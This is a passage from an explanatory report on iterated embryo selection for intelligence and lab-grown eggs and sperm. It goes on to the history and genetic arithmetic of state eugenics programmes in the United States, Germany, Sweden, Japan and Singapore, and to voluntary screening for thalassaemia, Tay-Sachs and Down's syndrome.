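| Best of 10, five rounds | under 65 | under 26 | under 18 |
| Best of 10, ten rounds | under 130 | under 52 | under 36 |

A realistic score therefore removes more than half of the projected gain, but the remaining gain is still large. If children averaged 36 points above the mean, the average child would outscore about 99% of people today.

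Repeated selection would also need far fewer births to change a population. If 1% of children gained 36 points, the national average would rise by only about 0.4 points, but the number of people with IQs above 130 would rise from 2,275 to about 2,900 in every 100,000. A single choice among five embryos with the 10% score would have to cover about 40% of births to add as many people above 130.

The expense need not prevent this. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis on gwern.net, gives a rough guess of $1 million to $100 million for a programme of about a dozen rounds, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that the fixed costs could be spread over many children.

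### How long would ten rounds take?

Sparrow adds up the time each step would take and estimates that one laboratory generation would last four to six months, which would allow 20 to 30 generations in ten years. Sperm take about 70 days to form in the body and might take half as long in a dish. Eggs take about six months to mature, though a laboratory might shorten that too. A fertilised egg needs a week to become an embryo from which researchers can take stem cells, and the stem cells need at least another four weeks to multiply.

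Cattle breeders have made the most detailed plans of this kind. Hou, An and colleagues (2018), in *Revolutionize livestock breeding in the future*, propose selecting and crossing cattle embryos in a dish, with each generation taking about two months. Mikkola, Desmet and colleagues (2024), in *Recent advancements to increase success in assisted reproductive technologies in cattle*, expect a generation to take three to four months.

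| Method | Time per generation | Generations in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional dairy breeding | 5–7 years | 1–2 |
| Dairy breeding with genetic scores | about 2.5 years | 4 |
| Cattle embryos in a dish, Mikkola and colleagues | 3–4 months | 30–40 |
| Cattle embryos in a dish, Hou and colleagues | about 2 months | 60 |
| Human embryos in a dish, Sparrow | 4–6 months | 20–30 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that one year in the dish could equal 30 to 40 years of conventional breeding. They use the standard equation for progress in breeding, which multiplies how strictly breeders select, how accurate their predictions are and how much inherited variation the population has, then divides by the length of a generation to give the gain per year. They changed only the generation time. With Mikkola and colleagues' slower cycle, the gain per year would be 15 to 28 times that of conventional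 breeding. Both estimates assume that neither the variation nor the accuracy declines over the generations.

### Variation and inbreeding

Inherited variation declines quickly if the breeding stock is small. If researchers started with one couple and crossed a brother embryo with a sister embryo in every round, standard inbreeding formulas predict that the inherited variance among new siblings would halve by the fifth round and fall to about a sixth by the tenth. With the 10% score, ten rounds would then yield about 36 points instead of 52. The final child would also have two copies of the same ancestral DNA across about 86% of the genome, compared with 25% for the child of an ordinary brother and sister. Most people carry a few variants that are harmless in one copy but dangerous in two, so inbreeding this severe would probably be disastrous.

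Researchers could limit inbreeding by starting with many donors. Ten rounds with no inbreeding would require 1,024 unrelated donors, because a person has that many ancestors ten generations back. Researchers would carry out 1,023 crosses and score about 10,000 embryos. They could use fewer donors if they accepted some inbreeding. Sparrow adds that they could bring in new donors at any stage, or freeze embryos and cross them with later generations.

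Using so many donors makes the child less closely related to each of them. If the intended parents were two of the 1,024, they would together contribute about 0.2% of the child's genes. They could instead cross the selected line with one parent's own cells as a final step. The child would then get half its genes from that parent but lose half of the accumulated gain.

Shulman and Bostrom thought this might make the method unappealing to parents. Sparrow goes further, arguing that a child of this process would have no genetic parents, because the embryos that supplied the egg and sperm never became people. He calls such children "orphaned at conception". Infertile couples can already adopt or use donated eggs or sperm, so he argues that only the hope of enhancing the child could justify using the method to have one.

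The best evidence that variation can last through repeated selection comes from maize. In 1896 Cyril Hopkins, a chemist at the University of Illinois, analysed 163 ears of one variety, which averaged about 5% oil. He planted kernels from the oiliest ears, and his successors did the same with each new crop. John Dudley and Robert Lambert reviewed the results in *100 Generations of Selection for Oil and Protein in Corn* (2004), by which time the high-oil line contained about 20% oil, several times as much as any ear in the original crop. When breeders reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations, the oil content fell, so the line must still have had plenty of variation.

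This makes ten generations of progress in a human trait genetically plausible. But the Illinois breeders measured the oil in the kernels every year, while iterated embryo selection would use only predicted values, because an embryo has no IQ to measure.

### Scores that wear out

A polygenic score can become less accurate over generations because many of its variants are only markers for a nearby cause. When eggs and sperm form, matching chromosomes swap stretches of DNA, a process called crossover, which can separate a marker from its cause. If a given marker and cause are separated once in 1,000 generations, 99% of their association survives ten rounds. At once in 100 generations, about 90% survives, and at once in ten, only 35% does. Scores with millions of variants mostly use close markers, so crossover alone would probably reduce their accuracy only slightly in ten rounds.

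Selection itself is likely to have a larger effect. An embryo can have a high score because of real genetic effects or because of errors in the estimated weights, and each round favours both. The variants with the largest weights also spread to every embryo first. The remaining differences between embryos then come from variants that the score measures poorly, so the score would keep rising faster than the trait.

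Hou and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might decline over several generations, and their plan for cattle includes a correction. Breeders would transfer some embryos from the selected line to cows, raise the calves, measure their performance and update the score. Doing the same in humans would require children from intermediate rounds to be born and grow old enough for their abilities to be tested. That would bring back the delay of many years that the method is supposed to avoid, and it would turn those children into test subjects.

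### Beyond the observed range

The projection also assumes that genetic effects keep adding up beyond the range in which anyone has observed them. Shulman and Bostrom's upper limit of 130 points is 8.7 standard deviations. If IQ followed a bell curve exactly, only about one person in a billion would be even six standard deviations above the mean, so the prediction can't be checked against real people.

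Nautilus' *Super intelligent humans are coming* reports that breeding has changed some plant and animal populations by as much as 30 standard deviations and that broiler chickens have more than quadrupled in size since 1957. The article extends the comparison to humans with IQs above 1,000, with the caveat that such scores may be meaningless.

Selective breeding also has side effects. The high-oil maize yields poorly, and fast-growing broilers are prone to leg and heart problems. Breeders can tolerate such effects or select against them once they see them, but researchers working with embryos could see only the side effects that some other score predicted. Sparrow concludes that the only way to find out whether a given genome produces an enhanced child is "to bring a child into existence and study them over their lifetime". A gain of 18 or 26 points would be much less of an extrapolation,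 since millions of people already score that far above average.

### Faults that build up in the dish

Each generation also adds mutations. A child ordinarily has about 70 that neither parent carries, so ten laboratory generations would add about 700 at the natural rate, and long periods of cell growth in a dish could add more. In ordinary reproduction, illness and infertility remove some of the most harmful mutations. In a dish, only mutations that stop cells or embryos from developing would be lost without screening. Researchers could sequence the embryos and discard those with other mutations they recognised as harmful.

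Epigenetic faults may be harder to control. These are errors in the chemical marks on DNA that determine how active each gene is. Sparrow worries that small errors, harmless in one round, could accumulate until the cells no longer made eggs or sperm, or until using the embryos would be irresponsible. He gives two reasons for optimism: the body resets most of these marks when eggs and sperm form, and researchers would continue only with viable embryos. But a viable embryo can still have a fault that affects health later in life.

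Evidence from cattle shows that the concern is realistic even without repeated cycles. Mikkola and colleagues report that laboratory embryos have more epigenetic changes than embryos conceived in a cow, which can lead to abnormally large calves. Only 45–50% of transfers result in pregnancy. The researchers recommend long-term monitoring of any animals bred through repeated laboratory generations before breeders adopt the method.

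### How close is IVG?

Mice are the only animals in which researchers have completed the full cycle. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi's group in Japan turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) notes that the resulting pups were healthy, lived normal lifespans and had pups of their own. According to Hou and colleagues, researchers also took stem cells from embryos made with laboratory eggs and turned those into eggs again, completing one turn of the cycle with no animal born in between. But the process was inefficient and relied on supporting cells from mouse fetuses. In 2023 Hayashi's group made eggs from the cells of male mice, and 630 embryos produced seven pups.

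Human cells have proved much harder. In September 2025 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group at Oregon Health & Science University published a method for making human eggs from skin cells. Vazquez (2026), in *Creados óvulos humanos fecundables a partir de células de la piel*, describes it as the technique that produced Dolly the sheep. The researchers removed the nucleus from a donated egg and inserted the nucleus of a skin cell. A skin cell has 46 chromosomes and an egg should have 23, so they then induced the egg to discard half of its chromosomes.

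They made 82 eggs this way and fertilised them. About 9% developed for five or six days, the age at which clinics usually transfer embryos, and none had a normal set of chromosomes. The eggs had discarded chromosomes at random instead of keeping one from each pair. If each chromosome has an even chance of staying, an egg will keep exactly one from every pair about once in 8.4 million attempts.

There was also no crossover. Even with the chromosome errors fixed, each egg would carry whole chromosomes exactly as the skin cell's owner had inherited them. Selection could choose between entire chromosomes but could not combine the best parts of two. The method also uses up a donated egg for every egg it makes, so it cannot supply the thousands that repeated selection would need.

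Conception, an American company, is instead trying to grow eggs from stem cells. In June 2026 it announced that it had converted human blood cells into stem cells and grown these into miniature ovaries containing early eggs, called primary oocytes. The company saw the structures that pair up chromosomes assembling in these cells. Pairing is necessary for crossover, so this method is more promising for iterated selection than the Oregon one. Conception has not yet grown the eggs to maturity, which is necessary before they can be fertilised.

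Laboratory-grown sperm are at a similar stage. Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Pennsylvania turned human skin or blood cells into stem cells and then into early sperm cells. Wen (2026), in *实验室培养精子* ("Growing sperm in the laboratory"), reports that the researchers mixed the human cells with supporting cells from the developing testes of mice and transplanted the mixture to the kidneys of living mice. The mixture formed tubes like those in a testis, and after six months the human cells had become spermatogonia, the precursors of sperm.

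Some human cells began the special division that produces sperm, according to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*, but none matured. Macaque cells stopped at the same point. Kotaro Sasaki, who led the work, suspects that mouse tissue cannot give primate cells the signals they need. He plans to test whether such cells function in macaques, because the same test in humans would raise ethical problems.

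Some people claim to have gone further and produced human sperm in the laboratory. Delange (2026), in *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*, covers researchers' scrutiny of these claims, points to unsolved scientific and safety problems, and regards commercial use as premature.

Forecasts for human IVG cluster in the 2030s. Hayashi said in 2025 that his laboratory was about seven years from making human eggs and sperm, and Mitalipov's group expected at least ten more years of research before clinical trials of its method. An earlier median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put the first birth from an egg or sperm made from stem cells in 2033. These dates are for a single laboratory generation. Iterated selection would need the whole cycle to work reliably many times in a row, and no method of extrapolating from mice can predict when that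 will happen. Laboratory eggs would be useful for selection sooner, because they would let a couple screen hundreds of embryos in a single round.

### Many generations and nobody to ask

If the cycle did work, ten rounds would take three to five years. Donors would consent when they gave their cells, and someone would agree to carry the pregnancy at the end. In between, researchers would make roughly a thousand decisions about which embryos should be parents, and nobody descended from those choices would exist yet to be consulted. Ten generations of living people would take 250 years or more, and everyone in them could refuse a partner, choose another or have no children.

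Sparrow notes that researchers could use every technique of selective breeding "without needing to persuade anyone of their mate choice". They would not violate anyone's reproductive liberty. A per-person constraint would protect the donors, the woman who becomes pregnant and, after birth, the child. It would not protect the intermediate generations unless embryos count as people, a question on which Sparrow takes no position. He mentions Jeff McMahan's view that an early embryo is not yet a human organism, in which case "breeding human beings" would be the wrong description.

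Existing restrictions do mostly concern embryos. Several countries prohibit creating embryos for research, which would block development of the method there. Sparrow expects these bans to weaken, because infertile people will want laboratory-made eggs and sperm, and scientists can only show that these are safe by making embryos from them and examining the results.

He also doubts that safety will be a lasting objection, because nobody knew that IVF was safe when doctors first tried it, and a child whose life is worth living could not claim that the method had harmed them. *Some doubts about in vitro eugenics as a human enhancement technology* (2014), a reply in the same journal, accepts the comparison with early IVF but denies that this makes the risks equally acceptable. The reply has a point, since early IVF gave infertile couples a child of their own, and iterated selection would not.

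Sparrow's use of the word "eugenics" also drew objections. *Reproductive technologies, risk, enhancement, and the value of genetic relatedness* (Sparrow, 2014) defends the word for any project that selectively crosses human embryos over several generations. The label fits the aim of changing inherited traits by controlling who reproduces with whom, but it fits the means less well, because earlier eugenicists could change later generations only by interfering with the lives of existing people.

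## What did state eugenics do to the people it targeted and to later generations?

Twentieth-century governments that wanted to change later generations had no laboratory method, so they interfered with their citizens' bodies and family lives. The United States, Germany, Sweden and Japan together sterilised more than half a million people, many on the ground that their children would be defective. While the programmes were running, some geneticists worked out that the effect on later generations would be small.

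### Galton's programme

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the science of improving stock. His definition, quoted in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* (Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues, 2021), covered every influence that gives "more suitable races or strains of blood" a better chance of prevailing. He measured how closely children resembled their parents and concluded that talent runs in families much as height does. The historian Emily Merchant argues in UC Davis' *Echoes of Eugenics* that Galton's programme was based on the assumption that rich and poor differ in inborn ability and that education cannot make up the difference.

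Eugenicists could try to raise the birth rate of people they thought superior or lower that of people they thought inferior. The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher worked on the first approach for much of the 1920s and 1930s. He believed that Britain's ablest families had too few children and that earlier civilisations had declined for the same reason. He proposed a family allowance large enough to give parents the same standard of living as childless people. Bodmer and colleagues note that later data did not support his assumption of a simple inverse relation between IQ and family size.

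Fisher and the Eugenics Society also campaigned for voluntary sterilisation of the "feeble-minded", then a loose label for people with mild intellectual disability. Fisher was a conservative, but eugenic ideas also had support on the left. In 1939, 23 geneticists, including the left-wing J. B. S. Haldane, claimed in a manifesto that a population could be raised nearly to the level of its best living individuals within a fairly small number of generations.

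### Carrie Buck

Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. Twenty-one American states had one by 1928, according to Truthout's *What happened after a nation methodically murdered its schizophrenics*.

Virginia's sterilisation law went to the US Supreme Court as a test case. In 1924 the state's institution for "epileptics and feebleminded" chose eighteen-year-old Carrie Buck as the first person to sterilise under it. Her foster parents had sent her there after she became pregnant, and she later said that a relative of theirs had raped her. Her mother already lived in the institution. At the trial a social worker testified that Buck's baby, then a few months old, did not look quite normal, and the state's experts claimed that feeble-mindedness had been inherited through three generations of the family. Buck's lawyer, a former member of the institution's board, called no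 witnesses for her.

The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927) by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination and wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." A doctor sterilised Buck that October. Her daughter made the school honour roll before dying of an illness at eight. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in all, about a third of them in California.

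### Germany

German officials studied the American laws. *Kallmann Syndrome*, an article about the psychiatrist Franz Kallmann, reports that the Weimar government drafted a sterilisation plan in 1932 that drew on the work of Harry Laughlin, an American campaigner. The Nazis took power the next year and issued the Law for the Prevention of Progeny with Hereditary Diseases on 14 July 1933. The psychiatrist Ernst Rüdin helped write the official commentary on it. The law covered schizophrenia, manic depression, epilepsy, hereditary blindness and deafness, "congenital feeble-mindedness" and severe alcoholism, among other conditions. Doctors had to report patients to special courts, which could order sterilisation by force.

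Surgeons had sterilised about 350,000 people by 1939 and about 400,000 by the end of the war. More than 6,000 died from the operations.

In 1939 the Nazi regime began to kill psychiatric patients. *Psychiatry during the Nazi era* lists six institutions with gas chambers and describes how psychiatrists sat on the planning committees, reported their own patients and arranged the transport. The Mental Health Foundation's *Remembering the psychiatric patients who were victims of Nazi persecution* gives a recorded total of 70,273 deaths by August 1941. The killing continued by other means until the end of the war, and the Foundation puts the final number at 200,000 to 275,000. *Was the killing and forced sterilization of psychiatric patients in nazi Germany* (Thys, 2026) uses a figure of 300,000.

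### Sweden and Japan

Compulsory sterilisation also took place in democracies and continued long after 1945. Sweden passed its first sterilisation law in 1934 and a broader one in 1941. The 1934 law allowed doctors to operate without consent on people the authorities judged incapable of giving it. Everyone else had to consent, but officials often made sterilisation a condition for leaving an institution, marrying or having an abortion. Swedish doctors carried out about 63,000 sterilisations between 1935 and 1975, over 90% of them on women. Nobody can say exactly how many were forced, because many women wanted the operation as contraception, especially in the later decades. In 1999 the government began paying 175,000 kronor to each person whose claim it accepted.

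Japan's Eugenic Protection Act was in force from 1948 to 1996. Under its first article, its aims were to prevent the birth of "inferior descendants" and to protect mothers' health. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Case seeking state redress* (2024) describes how it worked. A doctor who thought that sterilising a patient was in the public interest applied to a prefectural board, which could approve the operation against the patient's will. In 1953 the health ministry told governors that restraint, anaesthetics or deception might be allowed where unavoidable. In 1954 and 1957 it complained that prefectures were sterilising fewer people than planned and urged them to meet their targets.

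One plaintiff in the case had lost her hearing to illness at the age of three. In 1960 she became pregnant by a man who had been deaf from birth. Her mother took her to a hospital, where doctors ended the pregnancy and sterilised her, counting the mother's consent as the couple's own. Another plaintiff, a girl with cerebral palsy, was twelve or thirteen when a surgeon sterilised her in 1968. Under a 1952 amendment, the state was by then also sterilising people for mental illness and intellectual disability that it classified as not hereditary.

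CathNews' *Japan's top court rules eugenics law unconstitutional* (2024) reports the Japanese government's count of about 16,500 forced operations and 8,500 with consent. A leaflet from Japan's Children and Families Agency also reports about 59,000 women who wanted a child but whose pregnancies doctors ended.

On 3 July 2024 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the sterilisation provisions had always violated the constitution's guarantees of personal dignity and equality. It refused to let the state rely on a twenty-year time limit for claims. It also counted operations done with consent as forced, because the law had no safeguard to ensure that consent was free. Parliament passed a compensation law that October. A sterilised person can claim 15 million yen (roughly $100,000), a spouse 5 million, and a woman who had an abortion under the eugenic law 2 million.

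Few sterilised people have received the money. Akinai (2026), in *旧優生保護法の補償審査* ("Compensation review under the former Eugenic Protection Act"), reports that by the end of September 2026 the agency had received 2,847 claims and approved 2,061. Only 933 of those approvals went to sterilised people themselves, under 4% of the number operated on. Many of the others have died. Records of many operations no longer survive, so the review panel accepts testimony that is plausible given the conditions of the time. Claims close in January 2030.

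| Country | Years | People sterilised | Rough share of the population at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907 to the 1970s | over 60,000 | 0.05% |
| Germany | 1934–45 | about 400,000 | 0.5–0.6% |
| Sweden | 1935–75 | about 63,000 | 0.9% |
| Japan | 1948–96 | about 25,000 | 0.03% |

### Recessive conditions and ninety generations

How could these laws have affected later generations if their genetic assumptions had been right? Many eugenicists of the 1910s thought feeble-mindedness was recessive, meaning that it appears only in people who inherit a faulty version of a gene from both parents. A person with one faulty copy would be a healthy carrier.

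Let q be the frequency of the faulty version, meaning its share of all copies of that gene in the population. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, a share q² of the population is affected and a share 2q(1 − q) are carriers. Suppose that no affected person ever has children. The parents of the next generation are then the other 1 − q² of the population, and the only faulty copies among them are the ones that carriers have, one each. The new frequency is:

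new q = q(1 − q) / (1 − q²) = q / (1 + q)

So 1/q goes up by one each generation. If q starts at 0.1, 1/q is 10, and it has to reach 100 before q falls to 0.01. That takes 90 generations, or more than 2,000 years.

| Generations of complete prevention | q | Affected people per 10,000 | Carriers per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 100 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 83 | 1,653 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 44 | 1,244 |
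| 10 | 0.050 | 25 | 950 |
| 22 | 0.031 | 10 | 605 |
| 90 | 0.010 | 1 | 198 |

The Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett used this result in 1917 to show how slowly sterilisation or segregation would work. He assumed that 1% of people were feeble-minded, which corresponds to q = 0.1. Reducing the condition to one person in 100,000 would then take about 306 generations, or more than 8,000 years. Progress is slow because healthy carriers have most of the faulty copies, 90% at the start and a larger share as the condition becomes rarer.

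Fisher replied in 1924 that the time needed for elimination was the wrong measure. By the same arithmetic, the number of affected people per 10,000 falls from 100 to 83 in the first generation, a cut of 17%, and most of the reduction comes in the early generations. He added that affected people do not choose partners at random. If they tend to have children with one another, more of the next generation's cases come from affected parents, and the first cut is larger.

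Fisher's arithmetic was correct, and a 17% fall in a serious disability would matter to any health ministry. But a fall that large requires the condition to be very common. Slater (1948), in *Genetics, Medicine, And Practical Eugenics*, points out that simply inherited abnormalities seldom affect as many as one person in 5,000. At that frequency, preventing every affected person from having children would cut cases by only 3% in the first generation, and halving them would take 29 generations.

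One way around this would have been to stop carriers from having children as well. Penrose (1946), a British geneticist who opposed the eugenics movement, estimated that about two people in three carry at least one serious recessive defect. A state that applied the policy consistently would have had to sterilise most of its population. (Carriers can now take a voluntary test before having children, which needs no sterilisation.)

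Feeble-mindedness was not a single recessive condition. Allen, in *Eugenics and Modern Biology*, describes the eugenics movement's belief that genes controlled most human traits, from extra fingers to alcoholism and pauperism. By 1928 the New Zealand press was reporting objections. The article *MENTAL DEFICIENCY* cited the geneticist T. H. Morgan's view that it was extravagant to claim a single hereditary factor for feeble-mindedness.

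Rüdin had found much the same for schizophrenia. If the illness were recessive, a quarter of the children of two carriers should develop it, but he found only 5%, according to *'Almost nothing is firmly established'*, a history of genetics in mental health research. He did not change his views and later worked on the German law.

### Traits with many genes

Intelligence and the risk of schizophrenia both depend on thousands of variants with small effects. For such traits, animal breeders use a formula called the breeder's equation:

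response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between a trait's average among those who become parents and its average across their whole generation. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in a given population, that is due to genetic differences. Strictly, only the part that adds up from parent to child counts. The response is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

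If a state sterilised everyone in the lowest 1% for some trait before they had children, the remaining 99% would average only 0.027 standard deviations above the whole population. With a heritability of 0.5, the next generation's average would rise by half of that, about 0.013 standard deviations, or 0.2 points on an IQ scale.

| Who becomes a parent | Selection differential | Gain in the next generation | In IQ points |
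|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone but the lowest 1% | 0.027 SD | 0.013 SD | 0.2 |
| Everyone but the lowest 5% | 0.109 | 0.054 | 0.8 |
| Everyone but the lowest 10% | 0.195 | 0.097 | 1.5 |
| Only the highest 10% | 1.755 | 0.88 | 13 |

Embryo screening would produce the same 0.2 points if about 5% of births involved choosing among five embryos using a score that explains 10% of the variance. Sterilising the lowest 1% would also leave the next generation with more than nine tenths as many people below the same line, because most people in the lowest 1% have parents who are not in it.

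Gains from sterilisation add up over generations, but slowly. Sterilising the lowest 1% for twenty generations, about 500 years, would raise average IQ by about 4 points, roughly what choosing one of five embryos adds for a single child. The last row of the table is closer to what the geneticists' manifesto of 1939 would have needed. Five generations at that rate would in theory raise the average by more than 60 points, but nine out of ten people in each generation would have no genetic children.

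The real programmes fell well short of the first row. None of the four countries sterilised as much as 1% of its population, and officials chose people for reasons such as poverty, epilepsy, sex outside marriage or deafness caused by illness. Choosing people for these reasons does not select those at the bottom of the range for any one inherited trait. The smaller the genetic difference between the people sterilised and everyone else, the smaller the selection differential.

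### Schizophrenia in Germany after the war

Germany came closest to carrying out a eugenic policy completely. Torrey and Yolken (2010), in *Psychiatric genocide*, estimate that the Nazi regime sterilised or killed between 220,000 and 269,500 people with schizophrenia, or 73% to 100% of everyone in the country who had the illness.

Few people with schizophrenia were left after the war, but the rate of new cases was unexpectedly high. Truthout, which presents the research as a reason to doubt genetic theories of mental illness, reports 48 to 67 new cases per 100,000 people a year in the city of Mannheim between 1974 and 1980. For comparison, *Prevalence and incidence of treated schizophrenia*, which uses German insurance records, reports 41.3 new treated cases per 100,000 in 2021.

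Several things make it hard to read the Mannheim figures as a failed experiment in genetics. The researchers had no comparable count of new cases from before 1933. Doctors also changed how they diagnosed schizophrenia, and war and migration changed who lived in Germany. Mannheim is a city, and the insurance records show a higher rate in large cities (48.3) than in smaller towns and rural districts (36.3 to 38.5). It is also uncertain whether the regime reached nearly all patients, since the estimate of 73–100% depends on how many people had the illness beforehand, which nobody counted.

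A larger problem is that even complete success would have been hardly noticeable. The effect can be estimated with the liability threshold model, which geneticists also use for embryo screening. If 1% of people develop schizophrenia, its heritability is 80%, and patients have as many children as everyone else, then preventing all patients from having children would lower the rate in the next generation by about 15%. Patients have far fewer children than average, so the expected fall is closer to 5%.

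Researchers would have needed to survey about half a million people before the programme and as many after it to detect a 5% fall reliably, but the pre-war surveys covered about 46,000. The post-war figures are therefore compatible with either high heritability or no heritability.

Killing or sterilising nearly a quarter of a million people with schizophrenia had no measurable effect on how often the illness occurred a generation later. Torrey and Yolken say this was predictable in 1940, because most people with schizophrenia have no family history of it and do not have children. Their figures seem to support this explanation, which is compatible with genes contributing to the illness.

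### Paying and persuading

Some eugenicists hoped to avoid using force. William Shockley, an American Nobel laureate in physics, proposed paying people who agreed to be sterilised, with more money for those with lower IQs. The United States never adopted the plan, but Singapore tried something close to it.

In August 1983, Singapore's Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew warned that many women with degrees were staying single, and that those who married had fewer children than women with little schooling. He claimed that about 80% of a person's ability was inherited, so the country would run short of talent. In 1984 his government introduced the Graduate Mothers' Scheme, which gave graduate women with three or more children priority in choosing a primary school for them. The government also set up an agency to help single graduates meet one another. Mothers with little education and low incomes could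 receive S$10,000 if they agreed to sterilisation after their first or second child.

The policy was unpopular, even among many of the graduate women it was supposed to help. The ruling party's share of the vote fell by about 13 percentage points in the election that December, and the government dropped the school priority in 1985.

The scheme was too short to have had a measurable genetic effect, but the breeder's equation can be used to estimate what it might have achieved. Suppose it had raised the share of children born to graduates from 4% to 5%, and that graduate couples averaged 1.5 SD above other parents in some ability with a heritability of 0.5. The parents' average would then rise by 0.015 SD and the children's by 0.0075 SD, or about 0.1 IQ points. This gain, which requires no surgery, is more than half the effect of sterilising the lowest 1% of the population.

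The two kinds of policy differ much more in whom they wronged. Carrie Buck and the plaintiffs in Japan were living people whom doctors operated on without their free consent, so what happened to them violated a per-person constraint. The Japanese court relied mainly on the freedom not to have one's body invaded against one's will, and did not have to ask whether the law had changed the population. The state now owes money to identifiable people.

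Offers of money are harder to judge. The court held that even asking for someone's consent under a eugenic law was an affront to their dignity. By that reasoning, Singapore's S$10,000 grant wronged the poor women who were offered it, whether or not they accepted. People who think adults should be free to sell their fertility would disagree, although a woman who badly needs the money would find it hard to refuse.

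The school priority did not interfere with anyone's body. If it wronged anyone, it wronged the children of less educated mothers, who already existed and now had lower priority for places at good schools. Their complaint would be about school places, and it would be just as strong if the government had favored civil servants' children for reasons unrelated to genetics.

A per-person constraint is even harder to apply to the matchmaking agency. The people it introduced could decline to meet, marry or have children. The less educated people it left out lost only access to a free service. Any child born to a couple who met through the agency would almost certainly not have existed without it.

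## How far have free choices and outside influence changed who is born?

Singapore's incentives ended too soon to measurably affect later generations. There is a much longer record of private choices. Since the 1970s, cheap tests have let couples learn a few things about a future child, such as its sex or whether it will have a particular disease, and millions of couples have acted on the results.

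### Thalassaemia in Sardinia and Cyprus

Beta-thalassaemia is an inherited blood disorder. People with the severe form cannot make enough haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and need transfusions for life. The disease is recessive, so each child of two healthy carriers has a one in four chance of being affected.

In 1977, when Sardinia had no way of preventing β-thalassemia, 120 babies were born with it. By 2018 the number was three to five a year, according to *From Prenatal to Preimplantation Genetic Diagnosis of β-Thalassemia*. Doctors carried out 8,564 invasive prenatal tests between 1977 and 2017, mostly by taking a small sample of the placenta through the mother's abdomen. If the fetus had the disease, the parents could end the pregnancy. Sardinians also have fewer children than they did in 1977, so the share of babies born with the disease is a better measure than the number.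 *Screening of Extended Family Members of Thalassemia Major Children* gives one birth in 250 before prevention and one in 4,000 after it, a fall of 94%. The remaining cases come from mistaken paternity, a decline in testing, and parents who reject abortion for religious or ethical reasons.

About 12% of Cypriots carry a gene for thalassaemia. If they chose partners without regard to it and nobody tested pregnancies, about 41 babies in every 10,000 would have the disease. *Global Globin Network Consensus Paper* places Cyprus among the countries where such births are rare or absent. Since the early 1980s the Church of Cyprus has required couples to show a certificate of testing before it marries them. The certificate does not give the result, and two carriers can still marry. Cypriots therefore have little choice about learning whether they are carriers, but they decide how to act on the result.

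Patients with thalassaemia in the countries with the best programmes now reach their forties and fifties on average, and women with the disease have children almost as often as other women. Some couples now knowingly have an affected child, and the number of affected births has stopped falling.

### Tay-Sachs disease and a gene that stays common

Tay-Sachs disease is a recessive disorder that destroys the nervous system and kills in early childhood. *The frequency of Tay-Sachs disease causing mutations in the Brazilian Jewish population* (Rozenberg and Pereira, 2001) reports that it affected about one in 3,500 Ashkenazi Jewish newborns and that about one in 29 Ashkenazi Jews is a carrier. Jewish communities began screening programmes in the early 1970s. *Next-generation DNA sequencing of HEXA* reports that almost a million people had taken the test by 1992, and that affected births to Ashkenazi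 parents had fallen from about 45 a year to three or four. This was lower than the rate among non-Jews.

Researchers offered carrier tests in Montreal high schools and found 521 Tay-Sachs carriers among 14,844 Jewish students, and 693 thalassaemia carriers among 25,274 students of mainly Mediterranean origin. *Genetic Epidemiology and Preventive Healthcare in Multiethnic Societies* reports that almost all the carriers later remembered their result and had their partner tested. Cases of both diseases fell by 90–95% over twenty years.

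Yet roughly one Ashkenazi Jew in 27 is still a carrier, because healthy carriers have nearly all the faulty gene copies. Among 3,500 newborns before screening, one had Tay-Sachs and carried two faulty copies, while about 121 healthy babies carried one each. The sick child therefore had less than 2% of the faulty copies. Even without screening, those two copies would not have been passed on, because children with Tay-Sachs always died too young to have children.

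Screening can help a recessive disease gene persist. If nobody screens, the deaths of affected children reduce the gene's frequency from q to q / (1 + q) each generation, the same formula that showed how slowly sterilisation would work. For Tay-Sachs, q is about 1/59, so it would fall by less than 2%, to 1/60. If carriers avoid marrying one another, no affected children are conceived and the frequency stays at 1/59. If two carriers do marry, end an affected pregnancy and try again, their next healthy child has a two-thirds chance of being a carrier. If every such couple replaces the lost pregnancy, the gene declines about a third more slowly than if none do.

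So the disease would return at nearly its old rate within a generation if couples stopped testing. Eugenicists wanted the opposite, to remove faulty genes for good. People who carry the gene still have as many children as anyone else.

Programmes of this kind are expanding from one disease to many. *Expanded universal carrier screening and its implementation* describes programmes around the world, mostly for a single condition, that have cut affected births by up to 95%. Since 2019, Belgium has offered a much broader test, which covers more than 2,500 serious conditions and costs a couple €1,500. The Brussels Times' *Belgian parents increasingly opt for regular medical screenings* (2026) reports that just over 400 couples in Flanders had taken it by late November, a third more than the year before. Flanders has about 60,000 births a year, so fewer than one couple took the test for every hundred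 births.

### Down's syndrome in Europe

Most people with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of chromosome 21, which usually arises by chance when an egg forms. The risk rises steeply with the mother's age. *Total and live birth prevalence of singleton pregnancies with Down's syndrome* (Sebire, Wood and colleagues, 2026) found 5.4 cases per 10,000 live births among women under 25 in Scotland and 38.9 among those aged 40 or older.

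Prenatal testing has reduced the number of babies born with Down's syndrome. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital and several Down's syndrome organisations estimated how many would have been born in 2011–2015 if nobody had ended a pregnancy because of the condition. The actual number was 54% lower in Europe as a whole and 83% lower in Spain, but no lower in Malta, which severely restricts abortion. The team estimated a 33% reduction in the United States.

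Measured against the past, the fall is much smaller. Down Syndrome Education International (2020) gives a decline of 11% in Europe over the thirty years to 2011–2015. Women were having children later, which raised the number of affected pregnancies at the same time as more of them took the test. Dutch figures in *Older mothers and increased impact of prenatal screening* separate the two effects:

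| Netherlands, per 10,000 live births | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
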